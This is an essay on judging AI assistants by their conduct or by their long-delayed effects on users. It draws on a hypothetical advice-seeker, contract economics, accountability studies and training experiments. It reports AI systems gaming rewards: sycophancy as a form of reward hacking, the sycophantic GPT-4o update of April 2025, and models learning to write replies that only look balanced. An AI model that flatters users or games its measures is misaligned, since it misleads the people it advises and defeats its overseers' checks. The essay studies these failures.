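# Judging AI systems by their conduct or by their results when effects on people take months

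## Two ways to judge an AI system, and why slow effects make the choice hard

Conversational AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are programs that answer questions in ordinary language. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, reports that at least 700 million people were using the leading AI systems every week by early 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). People use these assistants for homework and computer code, where mistakes usually show quickly. They also ask for advice about quarrels, career decisions and grief, and the value of that advice may take months to appear. Whoever is responsible for such a system has to decide what to judge it by.

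*Outcome-based oversight* means training, approving or correcting an AI system according to what happens after it acts. *Process-based oversight* does this according to how the system reasons or behaves, whatever happens afterwards. A hospital that counts how many of a surgeon's patients are well a year later is judging by outcome, while a driving examiner who fails a learner for not checking the mirror on an empty road is judging by process.

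### An assistant for personal advice

A hypothetical assistant gives personal advice to ten million people, and its developer replaces the underlying model every six weeks. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, updated its GPT-4o model less often, releasing five major updates in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

One of the ten million, call her Ruth, has fallen out with her sister. Most evenings she asks the assistant whether the quarrel proves that her sister cannot be trusted. The replies are kind and plausible, and none of them breaks a rule. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) describe a very similar case in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*. Each reply is acceptable, but over many sessions the assistant keeps confirming one account of events until the user finds it harder to consider alternatives.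 They use the case to illustrate a risk and do not claim that every system behaves this way.

Someone judging by outcome would want to know how Ruth is doing in six months. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* for assistants that serve users' long-term well-being, suggest looking for less regret, steady progress towards goals, better relationships and more accurate beliefs. Somebody still has to choose among these, and the choice isn't entirely neutral. A good result for Ruth may be a reconciliation, but for another user, whose sister really is cruel, it may be distance. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, therefore ask developers to state whose welfare they are pursuing, over what period and by which values.

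Someone judging by process would read the transcript and check whether the assistant asked what the sister had said, comforted Ruth without declaring her right, and mentioned that it had heard only one side. They could do this the same evening, and their answers would stay the same whether or not the sisters ever spoke again.

The two approaches can be combined. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an essay from Ought, the organisation that built the research assistant Elicit, places them at the ends of a spectrum and uses the example of an AI that advises a business. At the outcome end, the developer trains the adviser on returns and other long-term results, so that it favours decisions that look good in hindsight. At the process end, the adviser imitates decisions that a well-equipped human supervisor approves before the results are known. An adviser in between could shortlist the options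 that look about equally good in advance, then use predicted long-term results to pick one. Ought expects most systems to fall between the two ends but wants developers to move towards process, partly because outcome data for long-range tasks is hard to get.

### Three things called "process"

The word causes trouble, because writers on AI use it for at least three different objects.

In research on training, "process" usually refers to the model's reasoning steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) uses school arithmetic problems that a model solves line by line. Outcome-based feedback concerns only the final number. For process-based feedback, human annotators find the first line with a major mistake, then mark all earlier lines as correct and the rest, including that line, as incorrect. The distinction matters because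 a solution can contain a faulty step and still arrive at the right number.

Process can also mean the system's conduct towards the user: what it says, asks, leaves out and does. Ruth's transcript shows this conduct. *Conduct review* is the form of process-based oversight in which people or models read a system's replies and grade them against a written standard. One such standard is OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, covering matters such as honesty, flattery and when to follow an instruction. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance.

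Finally, the developer has its own procedures, which determine who tests a model before launch, which risks they must examine, and who can stop a release. OpenAI keeps these largely separate from the Model Spec. Its Preparedness Framework covers the risks of highly capable models and the safeguards they require. Following excellent procedures doesn't guarantee that a company's assistant won't flatter Ruth, and a careless company can release a good assistant by luck.

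From here on, "process" means conduct unless noted otherwise. Reasoning steps come up again mainly in the discussion of the training experiments, which provide most of the direct comparisons between the two kinds of feedback. Applying their results to advice requires care, because in arithmetic a computer can immediately compare the model's final number with the answer key, and no comparable check exists for Ruth.

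### Three uses of a judgement

A developer can put the same judgement to work at different moments, and each moment sets its own deadline.

| Use | Judging the assistant by outcome | Judging it by conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Training signal | Reward kinds of reply whose users report less regret months later | Reward replies that a reader grades well against the standard |
| Condition of release | Hold a new version back until a trial group has used it for months | Hold a new version back until its replies in test conversations meet the standard |
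| Monitoring after release | Follow users over time and compare them with similar people who do not use the assistant | Grade a sample of real conversations every week |

Training needs the most judgements. OpenAI describes its method this way: a model writes responses to a prompt, and the company rates them and updates the model to make highly rated responses more likely. People cannot rate everything by hand, so developers often train a *reward model*, a second model that scores the first one's output. A reward model is outcome-supervised if its training labels concern the final result, and process-supervised if they concern each step. In practice, developers combine signals. In 2025, OpenAI's included whether answers were correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users liked them.

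Deciding whether to release a new version takes fewer judgements, but the developer has to make them before most users have tried it. As of May 2025, OpenAI's checks before launch were standard test sets, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, safety evaluations, and trials in which a small share of users received the new version. In those trials the company looked at ratings, preferences between paired answers, and patterns of use. None of these measures is a late outcome. A developer who insisted on late outcomes could either delay each release by months or rely on what happened to users of earlier versions.

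Monitoring can continue until slow effects appear. Bengio and colleagues define it broadly, as tracking the impact and performance of systems in real use and correcting the problems that turn up. When effects are slow, though, the system may have changed before anyone can correct it. Six months after Ruth's first conversation, her assistant's developer has replaced the model four times. A finding about her concerns a version that no longer exists, and it helps later users only to the extent that newer versions behave the same way.

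### What a thumbs-up measures

Most assistants let users rate a reply on the spot. Suppose Ruth presses thumbs-up after the assistant tells her that she has every reason to feel betrayed. Her thumbs-up is *immediate feedback*, a rating that a user gives at the end of an interaction, before its consequences are known. Such a rating is neither an outcome nor a review of conduct, though it can be mistaken for an outcome because it comes from a real user, and for a review of conduct because it comes straight after a reply.

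*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training with simulated hindsight, defines the value of an interaction to the user as a sum over everything that follows it, up to some distant horizon, with later events counting for less. None of those events has happened when the conversation ends, so a rating given then can reflect only the user's forecast of the sum, which rests on beliefs the conversation has just shaped. An assistant can therefore raise its rating by leaving Ruth hopeful, without improving anything in her life.

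Ruth's rating shows whether she liked the reply, not whether the assistant's conduct met a standard. She cannot see what the assistant omitted, and a reviewer might mark the reply down for the very sentence she liked. Her rating is still useful because, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down often means that something went wrong.

Return visits are no better as a substitute. Li and colleagues distinguish between what the system does (it repeatedly endorses the user's view), how use changes (the user seeks advice more often), and what happens to the user (she finds human company less satisfying). More visits from Ruth could mean that the assistant is helping her or that she has stopped ringing her friends. Measuring for longer doesn't settle the matter either, because a developer can still measure the wrong thing. Denton and colleagues recall that the companies behind social media feeds learned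 to distrust clicks and turned to "long-term value", but then mostly measured it by whether people kept coming back.

Training on a measure like this invites *reward hacking*, behaviour that earns a high score without doing what the designers wanted. The best-known form in assistants is *sycophancy*, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Both *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) class sycophancy as a kind of reward hacking. OpenAI withdrew an update of GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was sycophantic. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

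Deciding what counts as sycophancy takes some judgement. Anderson and colleagues use the term only for unjustified agreement or endorsement, and separate it from empathy. An AI system can tell Ruth that the quarrel sounds painful without being sycophantic, but it would be sycophantic to tell her that her sister is plainly a liar after hearing only one side of the story.

### Slow, diffuse and confounded

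If late outcomes were easy to observe, a developer could skip the thumbs-up and train on them. Three difficulties stand in the way.

An AI system's effects on a person can take months to appear. The time between exposure to the system and the point at which its effect can be measured is the *lag*. Long lags are a particular problem for training, which Anderson and colleagues describe as one of assigning credit: as the delay grows, feedback becomes sparse and noisy, and training drifts towards whatever signal is plentiful. For example, if Ruth is happier in six months, it is hard to tell which of two hundred conversations to reward.

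Dentists avoid the wait by looking for plaque. Plaque is a *surrogate*, an early measure used in place of a late outcome. For Ruth, a surrogate might be whether she has seen any friends by the second week. But a surrogate is useful only to the extent that it predicts the outcome, and somebody has to follow people for the full six months at least once to establish how well it does.

The effects are also diffuse, meaning spread thinly over many people. If 100 in every 1,000 of the assistant's users would have become lonelier over six months anyway, and the assistant raises this to 101, then 10,000 more people would become lonelier among ten million users. To detect that difference reliably by comparing users with non-users, a researcher would need about 1.4 million people in each group, by the usual formula (a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of catching a real effect). A tiny average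 effect may also consist of serious harm to a few people, and Li and colleagues warn that searching subgroups for them will produce false findings unless researchers design the search well.

Companies also have less reason to invest in preventing harms that are "diffuse, delayed, or difficult to trace back to their source", as Bengio and colleagues put it. When a harm is spread across many people, each person often loses too little to complain about.

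Finally, the effects are subject to *confounding*, in which a third factor influences both use of the system and the outcome, so that the two move together without one causing the other. For example, people who carry walking sticks fall more often than people who do not, because unsteadiness leads people both to carry a stick and to fall. Similarly, Ruth's quarrel could both make her lonely and send her to the assistant every night. Li and colleagues note that when a user grows more isolated, the assistant may be a contributor to the isolation, a response to it, or both. Confounding can also hide a benefit, since people who carry sticks might fall even more often without them.

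The standard solution is to assign people at random to use the assistant or not, which makes the groups alike on average in everything else. Random assignment is hard to maintain for months when anyone can open the product on a phone. Many researchers instead run a *panel study*, surveying the same people several times without assigning them to a treatment. A panel can show whether Ruth's loneliness rose before or after her use of the assistant did, but it cannot by itself rule out that the quarrel caused both increases. Panels also lose participants between the first and last measurement, which is called *attrition*. If the loneliest people stop answering, those who remain will look less lonely than the original group.

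Remedies for one difficulty tend to worsen another or leave it unsolved. A longer follow-up allows slow effects to emerge, but in that time Ruth may also change jobs, make up with her sister or drop out of the study, and the developer may replace the model again. A larger sample makes small effects easier to detect but doesn't reduce confounding, so a researcher who makes the wrong comparison among ten million users gets a precise but wrong estimate. Denton and colleagues add that panel studies and repeated diaries are hard to run at scale, and that their results generally arrive after a model has been developed and rarely influence how developers train it.

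Much of the appeal of reviewing conduct is that it avoids the wait. An assistant rarely has full information about a user's situation or what she will do with its advice, and OpenAI gives this as one reason for writing explicit rules. But a reviewer who samples the assistant's replies to Ruth one at a time will pass every one of them, because the concern is the pattern of agreement over two hundred evenings. Writing the rules also requires evidence about outcomes, because whether an assistant should challenge Ruth on the first evening, on the tenth or never depends at least partly on how people in her position fare afterwards.

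## What theory says about judging conduct or results

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, who wrote Ought's 2022 essay, begin with tasks for which nobody has the results, such as long-range forecasts, government policy and people's own life plans. An overseer who can't check whether a piece of work succeeded can still ask whether each part of it was the right thing to do. Astronomers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly because they understood the plan and the parts, not because they had watched many similar telescopes unfold. Supervising process therefore lets developers train AI for tasks whose outcomes they can't supervise. Without it, Stuhlmüller and Byun expect AI to improve fastest where feedback is quick. Their examples include keeping people engaged with posts and persuading people in short conversations, which should concern anyone who makes chatbots.

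The next part of the argument is that outcome measures can be gamed. Any outcome measure the developer has will be a proxy, since nobody can write down "no side effects we would regret" as a number, and a proxy never fully separates what is good from what looks good. A capable system will eventually corrupt the measurement if that is easier than improving the world. If people instead build a system from parts whose jobs they understand, and approve each part for doing its job, there is no final score to corrupt. This protection is weaker in conduct review. Ought wants overseers to understand the components that produce an answer, but a conduct reviewer usually sees only the answer, and a model trained on reviewers' grades can learn to write replies that merely look balanced.

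Stuhlmüller and Byun also think the choice is hard to reverse. Once a developer tunes all the parts of a system together to raise one score, the parts lose their separate meanings and nobody can inspect them one at a time. They think either approach could still prevail, and conclude that developers should learn to supervise process now, before they badly need to.

They concede that a developer "could almost always do better through end-to-end training", at least on any one metric. The developer can start with the best set of well-understood parts, then adjust all of them to raise the score. This happened in image recognition and language processing, where the older structured systems are now much worse. But the developer can only use this advantage with a metric that is available during training, and it only helps users if the metric is the right one. For Ruth, the right metric is six-month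 well-being, but the one available during training is the number of return visits.

Judging the process also has a weakness, because Ought's approach depends on breaking a long task into short pieces that people can judge separately. That looks feasible for a literature review, where people can check whether a study was a randomised trial and whether its participants resemble the reader. Advice about a quarrel can also be broken into pieces, such as asking what the sister said, but it is much less clear whether good pieces add up to good advice over two hundred evenings.

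### What watching adds to results

Economists have studied a related problem since the 1970s. An employer wants good results from a worker whose effort she can't see, and the results depend partly on luck. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) uses the example of a machine repairman. The machine runs longer on average if he works harder, but the running time is random. If the employer sees only the running time, she has to pay him more for long runs to give him a reason to work. That makes his income depend on luck, which he dislikes, and she has to compensate him for it. If she can also find out whether the part that failed was one he looks after, she can pay him more when it wasn't, and both of them can end up better off.

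Holmstrom proved that an extra signal y is valuable if and only if it carries information about effort that x does not. This is the *informativeness principle*. In symbols, y is worthless when the joint probability density of x and y, given effort a, splits into two factors:

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x; a)

Effort then appears only in the second factor, which doesn't contain y, so anyone who knows x learns nothing more about effort from y. In every other case, some contract that uses both signals does better than the best contract that uses x alone, however noisy y is. An employer who observes the work imperfectly should therefore consider both the work and the results, even when the data on results are good.

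The principle assumes that the signal is free, and it doesn't measure how much the signal is worth. Holmstrom suggests saving money by investigating only after a bad result, or at random. Harris and Raviv (1979) showed that monitoring adds nothing when the worker doesn't mind risk. Holmstrom's proof also uses a mathematical shortcut that considers only small changes in effort. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2018) found a condition that works without this shortcut in *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*.

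A language model has no income to protect from luck, so the original reason for adding a signal mostly doesn't apply to an AI assistant, although luck in the reward still means the developer needs more training data. A bigger difference is that Ruth's developer can read every word the assistant wrote but doesn't know which words help, whereas Holmstrom's employer knows how effort affects the machine but can't see the repairman's effort. An employer who can see everything can use Holmstrom's solution, which is to name the right action and penalise anything else. The developer can't do this until somebody has worked out what the right action is. So late outcomes are useful mainly for deciding what to ask of the assistant, and less for detecting when it falls short.

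### When part of the work can't be measured

Paying teachers by test scores shows what can go wrong when an overseer rewards the measurable part of a job. Teachers may work harder, but they may also neglect curiosity and writing to teach what the test covers. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) mentions a teacher in South Carolina who even gave her pupils the answers.

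They model a worker who divides attention between tasks, for a fixed sum plus a rate α for each unit of measured performance. When the employer can measure only the first of two tasks, and the worker does some of both, the best rate is

α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more attention to each task is worth to the employer, r is the worker's dislike of risk, and σ² is the noise in the measurement. The C terms describe how the burden of effort on the worker rises, and C₁₂ matters most. If C₁₂ is positive, attention to one task makes attention to the other harder, and the best rate falls. If it is negative, the tasks help each other, and the employer should reward the measured one more strongly. The rate can reach zero or below even when the measured task is valuable to the employer.

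Their clearest case is a builder who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time but not his care or courtesy, and a job done with no care is worth nothing to her. The builder will willingly work a certain amount for a flat fee and doesn't mind how he splits his hours, so the owner can ask for a sensible split. If she adds any bonus for punctuality, he puts all his effort into punctuality. The best bonus is therefore zero, even if he doesn't mind risk. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmstrom describes moving from narrow models of performance pay to broader ones like this.

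Something similar may have happened with GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The parallel isn't exact, because a builder with no bonus may still act out of goodwill, while a model's behavior without a given reward depends on the rest of its training.

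Conduct, like results, has parts that are easy to measure and parts that are not, so the multitask model does not favor judging conduct over results. A reviewer can easily check that the assistant told Ruth it had heard only one side, but it is much harder to check whether the assistant said so when she could take it in. A developer who rewards only the statement itself will probably get a stock sentence at the end of every reply.

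James Q. Wilson, a political scientist, sorted government agencies in his book *Bureaucracy* (1989) by whether managers can see what their staff do and whether they can see the results. He called an agency "procedural" if managers can see the work but not the results. A peacetime army is procedural because officers can inspect drill and equipment every day but can't tell whether the training was any good until there is a war. An AI assistant that gives personal advice is in much the same position for at least its first several months, because evaluators can read its advice but can't yet see how it affects people.

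Wilson (1993), in *The Problem of Defining Agency Success*, sees limits in measures of both results and process. The share of a hospital's patients who recover may reflect the patients' habits more than the care. Police response times and arrest rates, which measure process, may have no relationship to crime. He advises the police to pick one neighbourhood and one problem, such as a bar with frequent brawls, and compare conditions before and after they act. A developer could do the same with one kind of user, such as people who have fallen out with a relative, and one change in the assistant's conduct.

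### People who answer for their methods or their results

Psychologists have compared process accountability, where people expect to justify how they reached a decision, with outcome accountability, where they expect to answer for how it turned out. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock did much to establish this distinction, and also found that accountability sometimes has no effect or makes judgement worse. In *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock review experiments that mostly favour process accountability, though they see blind spots in that literature. One common explanation for these findings is that people who must deliver results become anxious, think less carefully and stick with failing plans.

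The advantage of process accountability seems to depend on the task. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) ran three studies in which people made judgements from several cues. Process accountability consistently improved judgement in simple tasks, where each cue counts separately. This advantage did not extend to more complex tasks, where the meaning of one cue depends on the others. Giving advice about a family quarrel looks more like a complex task.

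Most of the earlier experiments also lasted a single session and used problems to which the experimenters knew the answer. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) ran a much longer one, reported in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*. For ten months, 1,850 volunteers forecast world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a given date. All received the same training. The researchers then randomly assigned them to be held accountable for the accuracy of their forecasts, for the process they used, or for both equally.

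Half of the process score came from behaviours that had correlated with accuracy in the previous three years, such as updating forecasts often and following links to news stories. Trained forecasters determined the other half by rating participants' written reasons. Participants knew roughly how the scoring worked but not which behaviours counted, so they couldn't just click on more links to raise their scores.

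Chang and colleagues measured accuracy by the Brier score, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. The outcome group's averaged forecasts scored 0.28, the hybrid group's 0.30 and the process group's 0.33. A separate group with no accountability scored 0.41, but the researchers had recruited it differently and had not trained it, so that comparison is much weaker. The process group's written reasons, however, were more useful to other forecasters.

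Forecasting questions kept closing throughout the tournament, so participants in the outcome group received an accuracy score about three times a month, and nobody disputed the answers. Ruth's developer would get one late, noisy reading per user, so the tournament doesn't show that judging by outcomes works better whenever a task is uncertain and lasts for months. Chang and colleagues also had only one chance to design a process score, and they accept that a different one might have done better.

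People who judge by results make the mistake of *outcome bias*, rating the same decision more highly when it happens to turn out well. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described the effect in 1988, in a paper whose first experiment had only 20 participants. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated that experiment with a plan registered in advance, in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the attempt as successful in its entry *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*.

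This is consistent with Holmstrom, who wants the employer to use results because the employer can't see the effort and learns about it from the result. A reviewer who already has everything the decision-maker knew learns little about that one decision from its outcome. If Ruth and her sister make up, a reviewer who knows this will probably grade the transcript too kindly. A developer who wants both kinds of evidence should therefore hide individual outcomes from the reviewers and compare grades with outcomes afterwards across many users.

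### Learning from a total

Researchers long assumed that a machine learning system learns less from a result than from a grade on every step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, the difference is smaller than it appears.

In this setting, a learner takes H steps in a row. At each step it is in some state, takes an action and earns a reward. Process data contain the reward for every step, while outcome data contain only the total at the end. "Process supervision" here means that every step is graded correctly. This assumption favors conduct review, because its actual grades come from readers who can make mistakes.

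Their method turns the second kind of data into the first. It searches a set of M candidate reward functions for the one whose step rewards add up most closely to the recorded totals. It then uses that function to fill in the missing step rewards, and passes the completed data to any ordinary learning algorithm. With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting error in the estimated value of a new policy (a way of choosing actions) is at most a constant times

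H^(3/2) · √( C · log(M/δ) / N )

where N is the number of recorded sequences and C measures coverage, explained below. The error shrinks as N grows, at the usual square-root rate, and the penalty for seeing only totals grows as a power of H instead of exponentially. In this sense outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, "up to polynomial factors in horizon".

The result is surprising because errors could cancel. A fitted function might overrate Monday's reply and underrate Tuesday's by the same amount, and still get the total right. The proof uses the fact that many sequences reach the same state by different routes and leave it by different routes. An error made before that state would have to cancel against every possible continuation, which is impossible if the errors vary much.

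A polynomial factor can still be large. For a fixed error, the bound on N grows with H³, which is 8 million when H is two hundred evenings. This bound is a worst-case guarantee, not a forecast of how much data a developer would need, and Jia and colleagues leave reducing it to later work.

The theorem is hard to apply to conversation because of C, the largest ratio of how often the new policy takes an action in a state to how often the old policy did. Suppose the old assistant comforted or challenged Ruth with equal probability each evening, and the new one always challenges her. If the state is only the date, the ratio for a challenge is 2 every evening, so C is 2. The ratio for the whole sequence of two hundred challenges is 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, and the theorem's advance is that it depends on C instead. But a language model's state normally includes all the text so far, so the last state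 contains the entire history. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that C then becomes essentially as large as the ratio for the whole sequence. If the old assistant never challenged anyone, C is infinite, and no one can learn from its records what a challenge would do.

A more basic problem for slow effects is that the theorem counts only sequences that already have a total. If the outcome is well-being after a year, then N is zero six months after launch, and the bound has no term for waiting. The theorem also requires the total to be the sum of the step rewards, but Ruth's well-being depends on her job and health as well as on the assistant. More data can average out the noise from such chance events, but it would not remove confounding.

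Developers also sometimes use outcomes to grade a step by restarting the model from that step many times and measuring how often it succeeds. Jia and colleagues show that this can work in principle if each action is graded by how much better it does than the policy's average from that state. Restarting is easy in arithmetic, but nobody can return Ruth to the tenth evening and try a different reply.

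The main theorem also assumes a fixed set of past records. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies learners that collect their own data as they go, and proves that outcome feedback can then be exponentially worse than feedback on each step. The "no harder" claim therefore holds only in some settings.

### How many people, and how many conversations

Judging conduct also has a more practical advantage, because it can require a smaller sample. At the usual 5% false-alarm rate and 80% chance of catching a real effect, a developer needs about 15.7/d² people in each of two groups to detect a difference of d standard deviations in their average well-being. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th, requires 1,570 people per group. At the same rates, reviewers need about 430 conversations from each of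 two versions to detect a rise in the share of bad replies from 5% to 10%.

| What the developer wants to detect | Needed per group or version |
|---|---|
| 0.1 standard deviations in well-being, nobody drops out | 1,570 people |
| The same, with 37% remaining after a year | 4,240 recruits |
| The same, adjusting for well-being at the start | 2,720 recruits |
| Bad replies up from 5% to 10%, perfect reviewers | 430 conversations |
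| The same, ten conversations from each user | 820 conversations |
| The same as the 430 case, but with imperfect reviewers | 1,060 conversations |

The 37% comes from a year-long survey of chatbot users. Recruiting more people makes up for the lost numbers but not for any bias in who leaves. The adjusted figure assumes a correlation of 0.6 between well-being at the start and at the end, which removes 36% of the variance. The adjustment also lowers the requirement without dropouts, to about 1,000.

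The figure of 430 is optimistic because conversations with the same user may be correlated. Ten conversations with Ruth provide less evidence than ten with different users, and even a correlation of 0.1 between conversations with the same user nearly doubles the figure. The reviewers in the last row miss a fifth of bad replies and wrongly flag 5% of good ones, which shrinks the measured rise to less than four percentage points.

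The comparison isn't quite fair, since a doubling of bad replies and a 0.1 difference in well-being may not be equally serious. Medicine offers a better one. Jonathan Mant and Nicholas Hicks asked in the *BMJ* in 1995 whether death rates or records of treatment would better reveal differences in hospitals' care of heart attacks, and found that records of treatment were far more sensitive. To see why, consider an invented example in which one hospital gives a proven drug to 90% of eligible patients, another gives it to 70%, and the drug cuts the risk of death from 12% to 10%. Detecting the difference in treatment takes about 60 patients per hospital. The death rates are 10.2% and 10.6%, and detecting that difference takes about 91,000 patients per hospital.

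Averaging dilutes the harm from bad advice in the same way. Suppose 5% of users get bad advice from the old version and 10% from the new one, and bad advice lowers a person's well-being by 0.2 standard deviations. Average well-being then differs by only 0.01 standard deviations, and the developer needs about 157,000 people per group to detect this, before allowing for dropouts. For the averages to differ by 0.1, each person who got bad advice would have to suffer a catastrophic drop in well-being of two standard deviations.

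Conduct can also be judged sooner than results. OpenAI updated GPT-4o so often that a study following users for twelve months from its launch would have described a model several versions old. Reading 430 conversations from each of two versions, at ten minutes per conversation, takes about 143 hours, or roughly a week for four people. OpenAI acted even faster in April 2025. It finished releasing a sycophantic update on a Friday, saw by Sunday that the model's behaviour was wrong, and began a full rollback on Monday, without waiting to learn how the update had affected users. However, some expert testers had felt before the release that the model was slightly off, and OpenAI went ahead because users in a small trial liked it.

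A twelve-month result can still be useful for later versions of an AI system if it concerns a kind of conduct they can share, such as questioning a user's account early on.

Hospitals can rely on treatment records because randomised trials have already shown that the treatments save lives. Developers of advice-giving assistants mostly lack such evidence for the items on their checklists. Suppose reviewers mark a reply as bad whenever it doesn't suggest talking to a friend, but the suggestion makes no difference to anybody. Reviewers could still detect a doubling of "bad" replies from the 430 conversations just as reliably, but correcting it would not help Ruth.

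## Training experiments that compare the two signals

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first broad comparison of the two signals on a task in ordinary language. They trained a language model with 70 billion parameters in several ways on GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic word problems with whole-number answers, and measured two kinds of error. *Final-answer error* is the share of problems the model gets wrong. *Trace error* is the share of correctly answered problems for which human raters find at least one faulty step in the model's solution.

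One solution shows why the researchers needed both signals. The problem asks how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice on each outing. The model worked out that he uses six a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and multiplied six by two to get the correct answer, 12. A program that checks only the final number would give this solution full marks despite the false statement.

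The most outcome-based method began with a model that was given only five worked examples in its prompt. The model wrote 96 solutions to each training problem. The researchers trained it on the solutions that ended in the right number, then repeated the cycle. The most process-based method trained the model to imitate the worked solutions that people had written for GSM8K. Imitation takes far more human effort, because people must write solutions that are hundreds of tokens (word fragments) long, while a final answer is only one to four tokens.

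The team also built outcome-supervised and process-supervised reward models, and used them to pick the best of 96 attempts or to guide further training. For the outcome-supervised model, every step in a solution was labelled correct if the final number was correct, and incorrect otherwise. For the process-supervised model, annotators marked the first major mistake in each attempt, meaning the first step that contained wrong information or that the model would have to undo to reach the correct solution. The team removed about a fifth of the data because annotators disagreed too often or a problem was ambiguous, which left 1,560 solutions with 9,856 labelled steps.

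| How the model learned | How it chose among 96 attempts | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome-supervised reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating worked solutions | Outcome-supervised reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, then final answers | Outcome-supervised reward model | 14.2% | 3.7% |
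| Imitation, then an outcome-supervised reward model | The same reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then a process-supervised reward model | The same reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Both signals led to similar final answers, but process-based training led to sounder reasoning. Uesato and colleagues report that training directly on final answers gave a trace error of 12.4% at best, against 3.8% for their best process-based method.

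The 12.4% trace error came from a model that had never trained on worked solutions. When the researchers started with a model that had imitated worked solutions, then trained it on final answers and used a reward model to choose among its attempts, trace error was only 3.7%. So a model that has learned good working can apparently go through a good deal of outcome training without losing it. The estimates are rough. Each comes from 200 problems, and the 12.4% could be as low as 2.1% if both raters had to see a mistake, or as high as 22.8% if one was enough.

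The outcome-supervised reward model was trained only on whether final answers were correct, yet its judgements of individual steps matched the human step labels 85% of the time and the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. This is probably because a model can recognise a sound step more easily than it can compute the answer internally. Using this reward model instead of the answer key as the training signal cut trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%, even without worked solutions. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a bad step seldom leads to the right number.

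Their rule is to use outcomes when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process otherwise. A chip designer can measure power consumption and area, so a developer can train a layout system on those figures without knowing how to grade each design decision. No such measure exists for Ruth, so the rule points towards judging the assistant's conduct. But that requires someone who understands the task well enough to recognise a good step, and people understand arithmetic much better than family quarrels.

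### From step labels back to final answers

For a while the evidence seemed to favour labelling steps. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used competition problems much harder than GSM8K. Their process-supervised model solved 78% of the test problems, substantially more than an outcome-supervised one, according to *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI released the 800,000 human step labels used in the work. Recchia and colleagues ask whether the method would carry over to medicine or law, where reasoning follows less clear paths and people disagree more about what counts as an error.

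Training shifted toward outcome rewards in 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes its training as outcome-only and contrasts it with OpenAI's approach, which outsiders believe combines both signals. Many developers have since trained models on problems whose answers a program can check. This approach is attractive partly because it is cheaper, since nobody has to read the working, and partly because a sound checker is hard to fool. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that a process reward model is itself a trained model, with biases that another model can learn to exploit. But outcome rewards are sparse, and a single verdict on a long solution doesn't show which step deserved the credit.

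Results from 2026 don't establish which signal is better. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, returned to GSM8K with a model of only half a billion parameters. Their process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, so it needed no human readers. The model answered 63.7% of problems correctly after training on this reward alone, compared with 53.8% after training on final answers alone.

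Their measurements contradict their further claim that the process-trained model's reasoning is better. On 45 test questions, about 10 of its solutions had valid reasoning throughout, compared with 18 for the outcome-trained model and 27 for a model trained on a mix of 90% process and 10% outcome. The process-trained model also padded its solutions with extra steps despite a length penalty, because rewarding each matching calculation encouraged it to produce more calculations. Conduct review runs the same risk if a developer rewards each good feature of a reply separately.

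In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026), training on outcomes alone made a model worse at abductive problems, in which it has to infer an explanation from the facts. Giving process reward a weight of 20% reversed the decline. But a small share of process reward doesn't always help. A mix of 10% process and 90% outcome was the worst of all the rewards that Palandye and colleagues tried, at 49.3% correct. The two experiments used different tasks and different ways of scoring steps, so neither is a safe basis for a general rule.

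### Why an answer key differs from an effect on a person

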